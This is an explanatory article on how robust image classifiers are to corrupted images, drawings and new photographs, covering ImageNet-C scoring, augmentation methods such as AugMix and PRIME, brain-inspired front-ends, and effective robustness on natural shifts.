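# How well image classifiers handle corrupted and unfamiliar images, and whether brain-inspired designs help

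## What robustness means here, and what can be borrowed from biology

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a picture. The best ones are neural networks, which are large collections of simple numerical units joined by connections whose strengths change during training. They make few mistakes on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy often falls when the picture is noisy, blurred or foggy, or is a drawing. The less a classifier's accuracy falls on such pictures, the more robust researchers call it. People handle most of these pictures easily, so some researchers have copied parts of animal vision into artificial networks, hoping to make them more robust.

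A classifier may correctly name the bananas in a photograph but give an unrelated answer once enough noise is added, while a person still sees bananas. Noise is the random speckle that a camera produces in poor light, and it changes every pixel a little. Fog pales the colours and weakens the edges. A pencil drawing lacks the yellow and the texture of the skin, leaving little but the outline. The correct answer is "banana" every time, but a classifier that depends on colour or fine texture has lost the evidence it was using.

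### How a classifier learns, and how researchers test it

Most of this research uses ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million training photographs, each with one label out of 1,000. The training program feeds in a photograph, compares the network's output with the label, and slightly adjusts the strength of each connection (its "weight") to make the right label more probable. It does this many millions of times. Researchers then test the network on photographs that weren't used in training. Its clean accuracy is the share of these photographs for which its first guess is right.

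Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, date the turn to neural networks to 2012. In that year's ImageNet contest, a network called AlexNet left the right label out of its top five guesses for 16.4% of the test images, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner. By 2023 the best networks did so for less than 1%. Error rates are higher when only the first guess counts. AlexNet's is 43.5%, and that of ResNet-50, a later network that many robustness studies start from, is 23.9%.

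Both are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN slides small filters, each a grid of weights a few pixels across, over the whole image, so a filter for a dark-to-light edge responds wherever such an edge occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to the results, and later layers combine information from larger and larger areas. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Every layer exchanges information between all the patches, so distant parts of the image can affect each other from the first layer. According to Wichmann and Geirhos, ViTs have been displacing CNNs as the standard design since 2020.

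Vision-language models, of which CLIP is the best known, differ in their training data. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together on pictures with captions, until a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest. The image network can be a CNN or a ViT, so when CLIP outperforms an ordinary ImageNet network, the cause may be the training data rather than the architecture.

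### Three kinds of failure

Common corruptions are image degradations, such as noise and fog, that nobody designed to fool a model. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) defined corruption robustness and built the standard test for it, ImageNet-C. If f(x) is the label that the classifier gives image x, and y is the correct label, ordinary accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y. Corruption robustness is an average-case measure, the probability that f(c(x)) = y averaged over a set of corruptions c, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world.

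A natural distribution shift comes from collecting different real images rather than altering existing ones by computer. Examples include photographs from unfamiliar settings and hand-made drawings. The boundary is blurry in practice, because a program can also turn a photograph into a drawing. In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) average results on five test sets under the heading of domain shifts. One of them, ImageNet-Sketch, consists of collected sketches, while another, Stylized-ImageNet, was made by a program that repaints photographs in a different texture. Whether a test is out-of-distribution (unlike the training data) also depends on the model. A drawing is new to a network trained only on photographs, but probably not to one trained on pictures from across the web.

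Adversarial perturbations are image alterations computed to fool a particular model. The attacker typically uses the network's weights to work out which tiny change to each pixel will mislead the network most. Wichmann and Geirhos changed each pixel of a banana photograph by at most 1% of its range, which made a ResNet-50 label it an African crocodile. Other changes of the same size produced the labels "baseball" and "power drill". People still plainly see bananas in the altered pictures. Adversarial robustness is measured by the worst case, which is the lowest accuracy that any alteration within a small size limit can cause.

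Attacks of this kind have their own large literature. They matter to the question of noise, fog and drawings mainly because several brain-inspired designs are reported with a single score that combines attacks and corruptions. The two parts have to be separated to learn how well a design handles either.

### From the eye to the object areas of the brain

Physiologists know the relevant pathway best in macaque monkeys. Signals leave the retina, pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, and reach the primary visual cortex (V1). They then travel through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) put the delay at about 10 milliseconds per cortical area, so activity specific to the image has spread through much of IT about 100 milliseconds after the light arrives.

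Cells in the retina and LGN have a centre-surround layout. Light on a small central spot excites the cell and light on the ring around it inhibits the cell, or the reverse. Modellers usually write this as a difference of two bell curves. At distance r from the centre, the weight that the cell gives to light is

w(r) = exp(−r²/a²) − k · exp(−r²/b²),

where a is the radius of the centre, b the larger radius of the surround, and k the surround's relative strength. Over an evenly lit area the two terms largely cancel. At an edge they do not, which is why the layout sharpens contrast and helps to pick out edges, as Babaiee (2024), in *Neural Echos*, points out.

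The early visual system also adjusts to the scene. In light adaptation, responses come to reflect how far each point departs from the average brightness. Piper and colleagues imitate this by subtracting the image's mean from every pixel and dividing by that mean, so doubling the light everywhere leaves the result unchanged. Contrast normalisation makes a similar adjustment for contrast. *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* describes it as an automatic gain control, in which the activity of neighbouring neurons scales each neuron's response. In its simplest form the response is D / (s + N), where D is the neuron's own input, N is the summed input of the neighbourhood, and s is a constant. With D = 10, N = 90 and s = 10, the response is 0.10. If fog halves all the contrasts, D becomes 5 and N becomes 45, but the response falls only to 0.09. This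 is the main reason to think normalisation might help a network in fog.

V1 neurons respond to edges and bars at particular orientations. The usual model is a Gabor filter, a small patch of stripes that fades towards its rim. DiCarlo and colleagues return to the scheme that physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed in 1962. In it, a simple cell combines several LGN inputs, roughly as a logical AND, so it responds best to one orientation at one location. A complex cell pools simple cells of the same orientation, roughly as an OR, so it tolerates small shifts in position. CNNs alternate filtering and pooling in much the same way, so they already share part of V1's design.

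Neurons are also noisy. When a V1 neuron responds to the same picture repeatedly, its number of spikes (electrical pulses) varies from trial to trial, with a variance about equal to the mean. In the retina and LGN, the variance is smaller than the mean. Whether this variability is useful in the brain is unknown, but it matters a good deal in artificial networks.

Further along, some V4 neurons respond to the curvature of an object's boundary, and IT neurons respond to more complex shapes, according to *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*. DiCarlo and colleagues describe the route as a gradual untangling. In the retina, the activity patterns that a car produces from different angles and distances are thoroughly mixed up with those from other objects. In IT, a simple weighted sum over a few hundred neurons is enough to tell the objects apart, and the same sum still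 works after moderate changes in an object's position or size. A classifier's last layer also computes weighted sums, which makes IT an attractive target for imitation.

The description so far covers only forward connections. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, every forward connection in the pathway has one or more other connections running alongside it, and many of these carry signals from later areas back to earlier ones. Researchers disagree about what this feedback contributes. DiCarlo and colleagues think the simplest hypothesis is that rapid object recognition needs no feedback between areas, though they accept that heavy clutter or an ambiguous image probably does require it. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* develops a theory for hidden or degraded objects, and notes that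 feedback can act on the area below within 10 milliseconds. Both accounts therefore leave room for feedback to help with poor images, which are the ones classifiers need help with.

### What a designer can borrow

The most direct way to borrow from biology is to copy its circuitry. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues replaced the first layers of a CNN with a fixed model of V1 made of Gabor filters, simple and complex cells, and noise. Piper and colleagues put a model of the retina and LGN in front of that V1 model. Designs with feedback connections also copy circuitry. An advantage of this approach is that researchers can remove one component, retrain the network and measure the difference, which is called ablation.

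Designers can also borrow from recorded brain activity. They leave the architecture alone and train the network both to name the object and to produce internal activity that resembles what electrodes or scanners recorded from an animal or a person looking at the same pictures. Li and colleagues did this in 2019 with recordings from mouse V1. Their networks, which classified greyscale versions of the very small pictures in CIFAR, became more robust to noise and to attacks. Dapello and colleagues fairly object that nobody can tell which property of mouse V1 is responsible for any improvement. They add that mice have much poorer eyesight than monkeys or people.

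Human judgements or preferences are far easier to collect than recordings. People can say which two of three pictures look most alike, or which of two answers they prefer, and training can push a network towards the same choices. These data show what people conclude from a picture but not how they reach that conclusion, so the network may reach it by a different process.

The last thing to borrow is the way visual experience develops. A classifier is trained from the start on sharp, unrelated photographs in random order. An infant's sight is blurred and weak in colour at first and improves over months, and the infant sees the same objects continuously as they and its eyes move. There is physiological evidence that this continuity matters. DiCarlo and colleagues estimate that eye movements alone shift the retinal image about 100 million times per year of life. They also cite experiments in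 which altering which images followed one another quickly changed how well IT neurons tolerated shifts in an object's position and size.

### What makes a comparison fair

The robustness of a network with a biological part is weak evidence that the part helps, because many other things raise robustness. The most obvious is training data. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a 2021 comparison of 52 networks in which architecture made little systematic difference, while networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human accuracy on distorted images. A fair comparison therefore requires that the brain-inspired network and the standard one have the same training images and, apart from the borrowed part, the same architecture.

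They also need a non-biological control of equal strength. A simulated retina that blurs the image should be compared with a network that applies ordinary blur, and a simulated V1 that adds noise with a network that adds as much noise in the same place. The more general competitor is data augmentation, which randomly alters training images so that the network learns to ignore the alterations. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls it a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness to corruptions, and lists brain-inspired architectures among the alternatives.

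The measured benefit of a brain-inspired design can depend heavily on the comparison model and the score, as Dapello and colleagues' results show. Their network with a simulated V1 beat the plain ResNet-50 by 18 percentage points on an average of attacks and corruptions. Nearly all of that gain came from the attacks, where accuracy rose from 16.4% to 51.1%. On common corruptions it rose only from 38.8% to 40.0%. A ResNet-50 with no brain-inspired components, trained on stylised pictures and on noise chosen to be difficult, reached 52.6% on the same corruptions, though it gained almost nothing against attacks. The training recipe therefore helped much more with problems such as fog and camera noise. The two methods may still add up, and Piper and colleagues tested this by training the plain network and the brain-inspired ones with the same augmentation.

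Any gain in robustness has to be reported alongside clean accuracy. The simulated V1 lowered clean accuracy from 75.6% to 71.7%, a larger change than its improvement on corruptions, while the rival recipe lowered it by 1.5 points. Some studies combine the two figures. *Burst Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), which tests networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, divides accuracy on corrupted images by clean accuracy. This ratio is informative when both accuracies are reported with it, as they are in that paper, but it can mislead on its own. A network that scores 50% on clean images and 40% on corrupted ones has a ratio of 0.8, while one that scores 80% and 56% has a ratio of 0.7, even though it is more accurate on both.

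Finally, the test must not resemble the alterations used in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, and to say so if they do. This matters because, in experiments that Wichmann and Geirhos review, networks trained on one distortion became better than people at that distortion but hardly improved on others. Even training on a mixture that included salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels) did not prepare them for uniform noise, which people see as similar. A brain-inspired network that adds noise to its own units during training therefore needs to be tested on fog and drawings as well as on noisy photographs.

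## ImageNet-C: fifteen artificial corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from the ImageNet validation images, which researchers keep out of training. They wrote programs that degrade each photograph in fifteen ways, at five strengths each, producing 75 altered copies that keep the original label. A researcher runs a trained network on these copies and counts the errors.

### The corruptions and the two scores

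Three of the corruptions are types of noise. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to every pixel, shot noise imitates the random arrival of light particles, and impulse noise sets scattered pixels to extreme colours, as bit errors can. Four are blurs, which imitate an out-of-focus lens, frosted glass, a moving camera, and a camera moving quickly towards the object. The four weather corruptions are snow, frost on the lens, fog and changes in brightness. The four digital corruptions are changes in contrast, elastic distortion (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

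A corruption may be hardly noticeable at the lowest severity but can severely degrade the picture at the highest. The programs also vary the corruption within each severity level, so no two photographs get the same fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich stored the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the noisy pictures are slightly compressed too. They also supplied four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens and altered colour saturation) so that researchers could tune their methods without using the fifteen test corruptions.

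The corruptions differ greatly in difficulty. AlexNet's error, averaged over the five severities, is 88.6% under Gaussian noise but only 56.5% under changed brightness. To put them on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by AlexNet's. If E(s) is the network's error rate on one corruption at severity s, and A(s) is AlexNet's, the corruption error (CE) is

CE = [E(1) + E(2) + E(3) + E(4) + E(5)] / [A(1) + A(2) + A(3) + A(4) + A(5)].

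The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the fifteen CEs, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A network can lower its mCE just by making fewer errors on every kind of image, clean ones included. The relative version therefore counts only the errors that the corruption adds. It subtracts the clean error, E(0) for the network and A(0) for AlexNet, once for each severity:

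relative CE = [E(1) + … + E(5) − 5E(0)] / [A(1) + … + A(5) − 5A(0)].

The relative mCE is again the average over the fifteen corruptions.

The two scores can rank networks differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AlexNet misclassifies 40% of clean images, and 65%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% of foggy ones as the fog thickens. A newer network misclassifies 20% of clean images, and 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of foggy ones. The foggy error rates add up to 400 for AlexNet and 350 for the newer network, so the newer network's CE is 350/400, or 87.5%, and it looks better than AlexNet. Its relative CE is (350 − 100)/(400 − 200), or 125%, and it looks worse. The newer network makes fewer errors at every fog level, but fog raises its error rate by an average of 50 percentage points, compared with 40 for AlexNet.

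JPEG compression is a real example of this. ResNet-50 has a CE of 77 and a relative CE of 132 on JPEG-compressed images. Compression raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 60.7% and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to about 47%.

Relative mCE can also mislead on its own. A network that guesses at random among the 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time on both clean and corrupted images, so its relative mCE is zero, which looks like perfect robustness.

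### The founding result

Hendrycks and Dietterich first tested networks that had learned only from clean ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

The mCE fell by almost a quarter from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they did better on all images, and that robustness in itself had hardly changed.

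That was true in 2019 for networks up to ResNet, but the same paper reported exceptions. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet whose layers combine many parallel paths, has a clean error only one point lower than ResNet-50's, yet its mCE is 68.2 and its relative mCE is 88.6. The larger ResNeXt-101 scored 62.2 and 80.1. DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, also improved on both scores, and larger DenseNets improved further. Ordinary engineering changes could therefore raise relative robustness without drawing on biology.

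Cleaning up images before classification had mixed results. Evening out local contrast lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 74.5. A standard noise-removal program raised it to 82.1, probably because it removed fine detail from images that had no noise. A simulated retina placed in front of a network could cause the same problem, since a filter that helps with one corruption can worsen results on the other fourteen.

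### Training on altered images

Training on the fifteen corruptions themselves would defeat the purpose of the test, so researchers have looked for other image alterations that make classifiers more robust to them. Early attempts with single distortions failed, but Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, got a better result by adding Gaussian noise to the training images.

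Rusak and colleagues continued training a trained ResNet-50 with noise added to half of the images in each batch and the other half left clean. The strength of the noise mattered a great deal, and the best setting was a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.9%. Part of that gain is trivial, because Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen corruptions and resembles two others. But accuracy also rose on the twelve corruptions that are not noise, from 42.3% to 47.1%. They attribute an earlier failure partly to the use of much heavier noise.

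They then trained a second, small network to generate whatever noise made the classifier fail most often, within a fixed total strength, while the classifier trained against that noise. Some images carried noise from earlier versions of the generator to keep the classifier from forgetting old patterns. When the generator treated each pixel separately, accuracy reached 51.1% on all fifteen corruptions and 47.7% on the twelve that aren't noise, only 0.6 points higher on those twelve than with well-tuned Gaussian noise. Combining stylised training pictures with a generator that could produce small clumps of noise brought accuracy to 52.6% on all fifteen. This is the method that did so much better on corruptions than the simulated V1 of Dapello and colleagues.

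Training against adversarial attacks, by contrast, can reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 29.1%, ten points below the ordinary network, and across the models that Rusak and colleagues tested, the losses were especially large for fog and contrast. A brain-inspired design that resists attacks may therefore not improve accuracy on weather corruptions.

AugMix uses no noise or blur at all. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, start with simple operations such as rotating, shifting and shearing the picture, or reducing its number of brightness levels. They left out operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness, because these overlap with the test. The program then works as follows:

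1. It builds three chains, each with one to three randomly chosen operations of random strength, and applies each chain to the original photograph.
2. It averages the three results with random weights.
3. It blends this average with the original, again with a random weight, so that the picture does not drift too far from a recognisable photograph.

The training program makes two such versions of each photograph and penalises the network for giving different answers to the original and the two versions. The network's answer to an image is a list of probabilities, one per class. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three lists and M is their average, the penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

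JS = [KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) + KL(p₃‖M)] / 3,

where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. The penalty is zero when all three answers are identical. Training minimises the usual classification error plus a multiple of JS.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test with very small pictures in ten classes. An ordinary network had an error rate of 26.9%. Random chains of operations alone reduced this to 17.0%, and adding the consistency penalty reduced it to 14.7%. Mixing without the penalty gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. Most of the improvement came from variety in the training pictures. On the full ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4, and its clean error also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%.

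*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) replaces the hand-picked operations with three broad mathematical families of changes: filtering the image with a small random grid of weights, displacing its pixels along a smooth random field, and passing its colours through a random wavy curve. Within each family it fixes only the strength and smoothness of the change and otherwise samples as broadly as possible, a principle known as maximum entropy. It then chains these changes and mixes the results with the original, much as AugMix does. With PRIME, a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 55.0% and its mCE fell from 76.7 to 57.5, while clean accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.0%. Accuracy improved most on the most heavily corrupted images, rising from 18.0% to 37.6% at severity 5, compared with 60.6% to 68.9% at severity 1.

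PRIME also works with other methods. Adding DeepAugment, which distorts training pictures by passing them through image-processing networks with altered weights, lowered the mCE to 51.3. Piper and colleagues later combined PRIME with their simulated retina and V1.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable. The ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 80.6 in the AugMix paper but 76.7 in the other two. Modas and colleagues measured the published AugMix network at 65.3, 11.4 points better than their baseline and close to the 12.2-point gain that Hendrycks and colleagues found. A method's gain over the baseline is therefore a better guide than its final score. Fischer and Alemi (2020) note in *CEB Improves Model Robustness* that research groups have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways. They also discovered, after training their CIFAR-10 networks, that a popular augmentation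 package had altered brightness and contrast, so the networks had in effect trained on two of the test corruptions.

### The objection that the training resembles the test

Training that excludes the fifteen corruptions may still include images that resemble them. For example, overlaying several sideways-shifted copies of a picture produces what looks like motion blur, without any blur operation. Similarly, PRIME's colour curves add no noise, but a rapidly oscillating curve turns small differences between neighbouring pixels into large ones, which looks much like noise. In a test with 100 ImageNet classes, these curves alone raised accuracy on noisy pictures from 27.3% to 67.4%.

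Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, turned this suspicion into a measurement. They describe an alteration t by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a trained network, written f(t). The distance between a training method and a test corruption is then

d = min over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖,

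where a runs over many alterations sampled from the training method, and c over examples of the corruption. Only the closest sample counts. Mintun and colleagues chose the minimum because networks learn well from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost none of it.

They calculated this distance for 512 training methods, one for every subset of nine simple operations. For twelve of the fifteen corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the ranking of methods by distance agreed well with their ranking by error (a rank correlation above 0.6). Brightness was one exception.

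Mintun and colleagues then built a new test, ImageNet-C-bar. They programmed thirty further corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, checkerboards that hide parts of the picture, and concentric waves. They set the strengths so that both tests would be about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. If augmentation had produced general robustness, it should have helped by a similar amount on both.

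| Training method (ResNet-50) | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain on each test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| Gaussian noise in patches | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 and 1.1 |
| Adversarial noise (Rusak and colleagues) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 and 3.8 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 and 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 and 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 and 9.4 |

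Every method lost part of its benefit, and noise in patches lost nearly all of it. The gains for the adversarial-noise and DeepAugment networks are approximate because those networks had already been trained with somewhat different settings. Of five robust networks that did not depend mainly on augmentation, three did better on the new test and two did only slightly worse, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

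The best available reply comes from Modas and colleagues, who ran PRIME on the same new test. PRIME raised accuracy from 40.0% to 49.6%, more than either AugMix or DeepAugment did. This 9.6-point gain is about 60% of PRIME's gain on ImageNet-C, and AugMix kept about the same share of its own gain. The researchers also say that PRIME may score higher because its training pictures are closer to the ImageNet-C corruptions. Measured in the feature space of another network, PRIME's pictures lie about twice as close to those corruptions as AugMix's do.

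The gains are therefore smaller once this objection is taken into account, but they do not disappear. Mintun and colleagues themselves found that methods with more varied alterations carried over better, as expected if variety makes it more likely that some training image resembles the next unknown corruption. The result for noise in patches is directly relevant to brain-inspired networks that add noise to their own units.

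A related problem is that many of the corruptions in ImageNet-C overlap. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, trained separate networks on each of the fifteen corruptions and measured how much training on one helped with another. A score of 1 means it helps as much as training on the other corruption directly, and 0 means it does not help at all. The noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped significantly. All of them damage texture, so a network that relies less on fine detail can improve on more than half of the benchmark at once.

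Adversarial noise training lowered the average CE from 81 to 60 on the three noises, four blurs and pixelation, but only from 73 to 68 on the other seven corruptions. Laugros and colleagues also tested two corruptions that overlap with none of the fifteen, a plain border around the picture and a plain square covering part of it. Three of four supposedly robust networks did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on both. DeepAugment's CE on the pictures with squares was 72, compared with 63 for the ResNet-50. The fourth network, AugMix, did slightly better than the ResNet-50 on borders and the same on squares.

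### CNNs and vision transformers

Vision transformers have a reputation for handling corruptions better than CNNs. Modas and colleagues repeat this finding, but only for transformers trained on a great deal of data. A fair comparison between the two architectures has to match the training data, training recipe and network size.

The training recipe alone can make a large difference, since PRIME lowered the mCE of an unchanged ResNet-50 by 19 points. Fischer and Alemi trained ResNets of different depths and widths with other settings held constant, and those with higher capacity did better on ImageNet-C. Scores also vary widely among transformers. *DINOv2* (2023) reports an ImageNet-C score of 61.4, where lower is better, for a very large transformer trained with MAE on the standard ImageNet photographs. A smaller one trained with iBOT on the much bigger ImageNet-22k collection scored 43.9.

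Mintun and colleagues tested a small vision transformer, ViT-S, and ResNeSt-50d, a modernised relative of ResNet-50. The transformer's error was 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on ImageNet-C-bar, and the CNN's was 44.4% and 41.6%. The ordinary ResNet-50 had an error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C. The advantage of almost 14 points that ViT-S has over ResNet-50 does not by itself show that the transformer design helps, because a better CNN has the same advantage. However, the two newer networks were trained with different recipes, so their similar scores do not prove that the architectures are equally robust.

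Architecture may matter more for particular corruptions. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Tu and colleagues tested 84 CLIP models under ten types of corruption and found that the design of the image network strongly affected sensitivity to blur. However, these comparisons do not establish that transformers keep any advantage in overall score once training recipe, size and data are equal. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a comparison of 52 networks in which training data mattered far more than architecture, which also gives little reason to expect a large advantage.

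### Recent models and the room left for improvement

The strongest results now come from very large networks that learn general-purpose descriptions of images. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision transformer with seven billion weights that learns from photographs without labels or captions. Its developers froze the network and trained only a final classification layer on ImageNet. The model achieved the best ImageNet-C result in a comparison that included its predecessor, DINOv2, and leading models trained on captioned images.

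DINOv2's scores show how much classifiers have improved since 2019. In *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024), its small, base and large versions, which all depend on a collection of 142 million images, score 54.3, 42.8 and 31.4. The same paper introduces Proteus, which trains a new network to imitate DINOv2 using only the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The large version of Proteus scores 29.9, so a network can acquire robustness from a teacher without access to the teacher's training set. More data does not guarantee a better score. OpenCLIP's very large model, trained on about two billion captioned web images, scored 45.3 in the *DINOv2* comparison.

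AlexNet's average error rate on ImageNet-C is about 79%, so an mCE of 30 corresponds to an error rate of roughly 24% on corrupted images. The large Proteus network has an error rate of about 14% on clean images, so corruption adds about 10 percentage points, compared with about 37 for the ordinary ResNet-50. DINOv3 has probably narrowed this gap further. Some of this progress may not reflect robustness to unfamiliar images, because web-scale training collections may contain many blurred and compressed pictures. The newer LAION-C test is designed to avoid this problem.

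Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C to study how to steer a network's internal activity, leaves out severity 5 because the object is often no longer visible. At severity 4, Gaussian and shot noise were the only corruptions that consistently lowered accuracy across the networks it tested. Heavy noise is therefore one area where a better design could still help.

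Milder changes also cause problems. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of everyday alteration, such as JPEG compression and changes in brightness and contrast. They compared the list of numbers each model produced for an image before and after the change, and judged that the models were generally not robust. The alterations also made classifiers built on these lists less accurate. Additional training reduced the problem without making the models less useful.

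Researchers have also applied the mCE to models that answer questions about pictures, and different models again do best on different scores. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses 49 types of corruption and replaces AlexNet with a newer reference model. The Qwen models, which are accurate to begin with, tend to have a lower mCE than InternVL3.5. InternVL3.5 does better on a second score, which compares the damage from corruption with how much the model gains from seeing the picture at all.

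## New photographs, drawings and CLIP: robustness to natural shifts

Programs generate the corruptions in ImageNet-C, whereas natural shifts come from new photographs or drawings, so nobody can specify exactly how these images differ from the training set. Before CLIP appeared in 2021, training on more data was almost the only method that raised accuracy on such images beyond what accuracy on the standard test set predicted, and it helped only a little. CLIP did far better, and researchers have since argued about how much of its success counts as robustness.

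### Five test sets

Of these test sets, ImageNetV2 differs least from the original ImageNet. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11% to 14%. The networks' ranking stayed almost the same, and each point gained on the old test brought more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had tuned their networks to the old test set through years of reuse, because the top networks should then have lost their lead on new pictures. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that the networks could not handle even that small difference.

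A network can often classify an object from its usual surroundings, so Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built the ObjectNet test set from photographs with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. *ObjectNet* reports that performance drops by 40% to 45% compared with other test sets.

Two test sets replace photographs with artwork. ImageNet-R, introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), contains renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings and sculptures. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches and has the same classes and size as the ImageNet validation set. Wang, Ge and colleagues made it for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), to test networks they had trained to depend less on local colour and texture.

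ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 network misclassified. Its makers downloaded labelled pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran the network on them. According to *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), they deleted every picture that the network classified correctly or for which it gave the right label more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained. After further selection by hand, the finished set has 7,500 images in 200 classes, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) reports.

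### Clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) made the largest early comparison in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including seven natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests made from video frames. For each shift, they plotted every model's accuracy on the shifted pictures against its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

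Among the 78 models with ordinary ImageNet training, from AlexNet to much newer designs, accuracy on the shifted pictures rose almost linearly with clean accuracy. Clean accuracy accounted for practically all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and for 95% of it on ObjectNet. Every model did worse on the shifted pictures, although people do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Better architectures raised both clean and shifted accuracy, but shifted accuracy hardly ever differed much from what clean accuracy predicted.

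ImageNet-A was different because its makers had filtered the pictures in a way that made the set very hard for ResNet-50 and weaker models. Those less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet brought at least eight on ImageNet-A, so later networks improved quickly.

Since clean accuracy explains so much, Taori and colleagues proposed to subtract its effect. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with clean accuracy x. A model's effective robustness is then

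ρ = shifted accuracy − β(clean accuracy).

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

The line is straight only on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, fitted it to the models from the Taori testbed, using each model's average accuracy over the five test sets described above. The result was

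logit(shifted accuracy) = 0.76 × logit(clean accuracy) − 1.49,

with a correlation of 0.99. For a model with 76% clean accuracy, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The odds of a right answer are 0.76 / 0.24, or 3.17, and their logarithm is 1.15.
2. Multiplying by the slope of 0.76 gives 0.88, and subtracting 1.49 gives −0.61.
3. Converting back to an accuracy gives 1 / (1 + e^0.61), or about 35%.

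A model with 76% clean accuracy that scores 60% on the shifted sets therefore has about 25 points of effective robustness. Its accuracy is still 16 points lower than on clean images, so a shift can cause errors even in a model with positive effective robustness.

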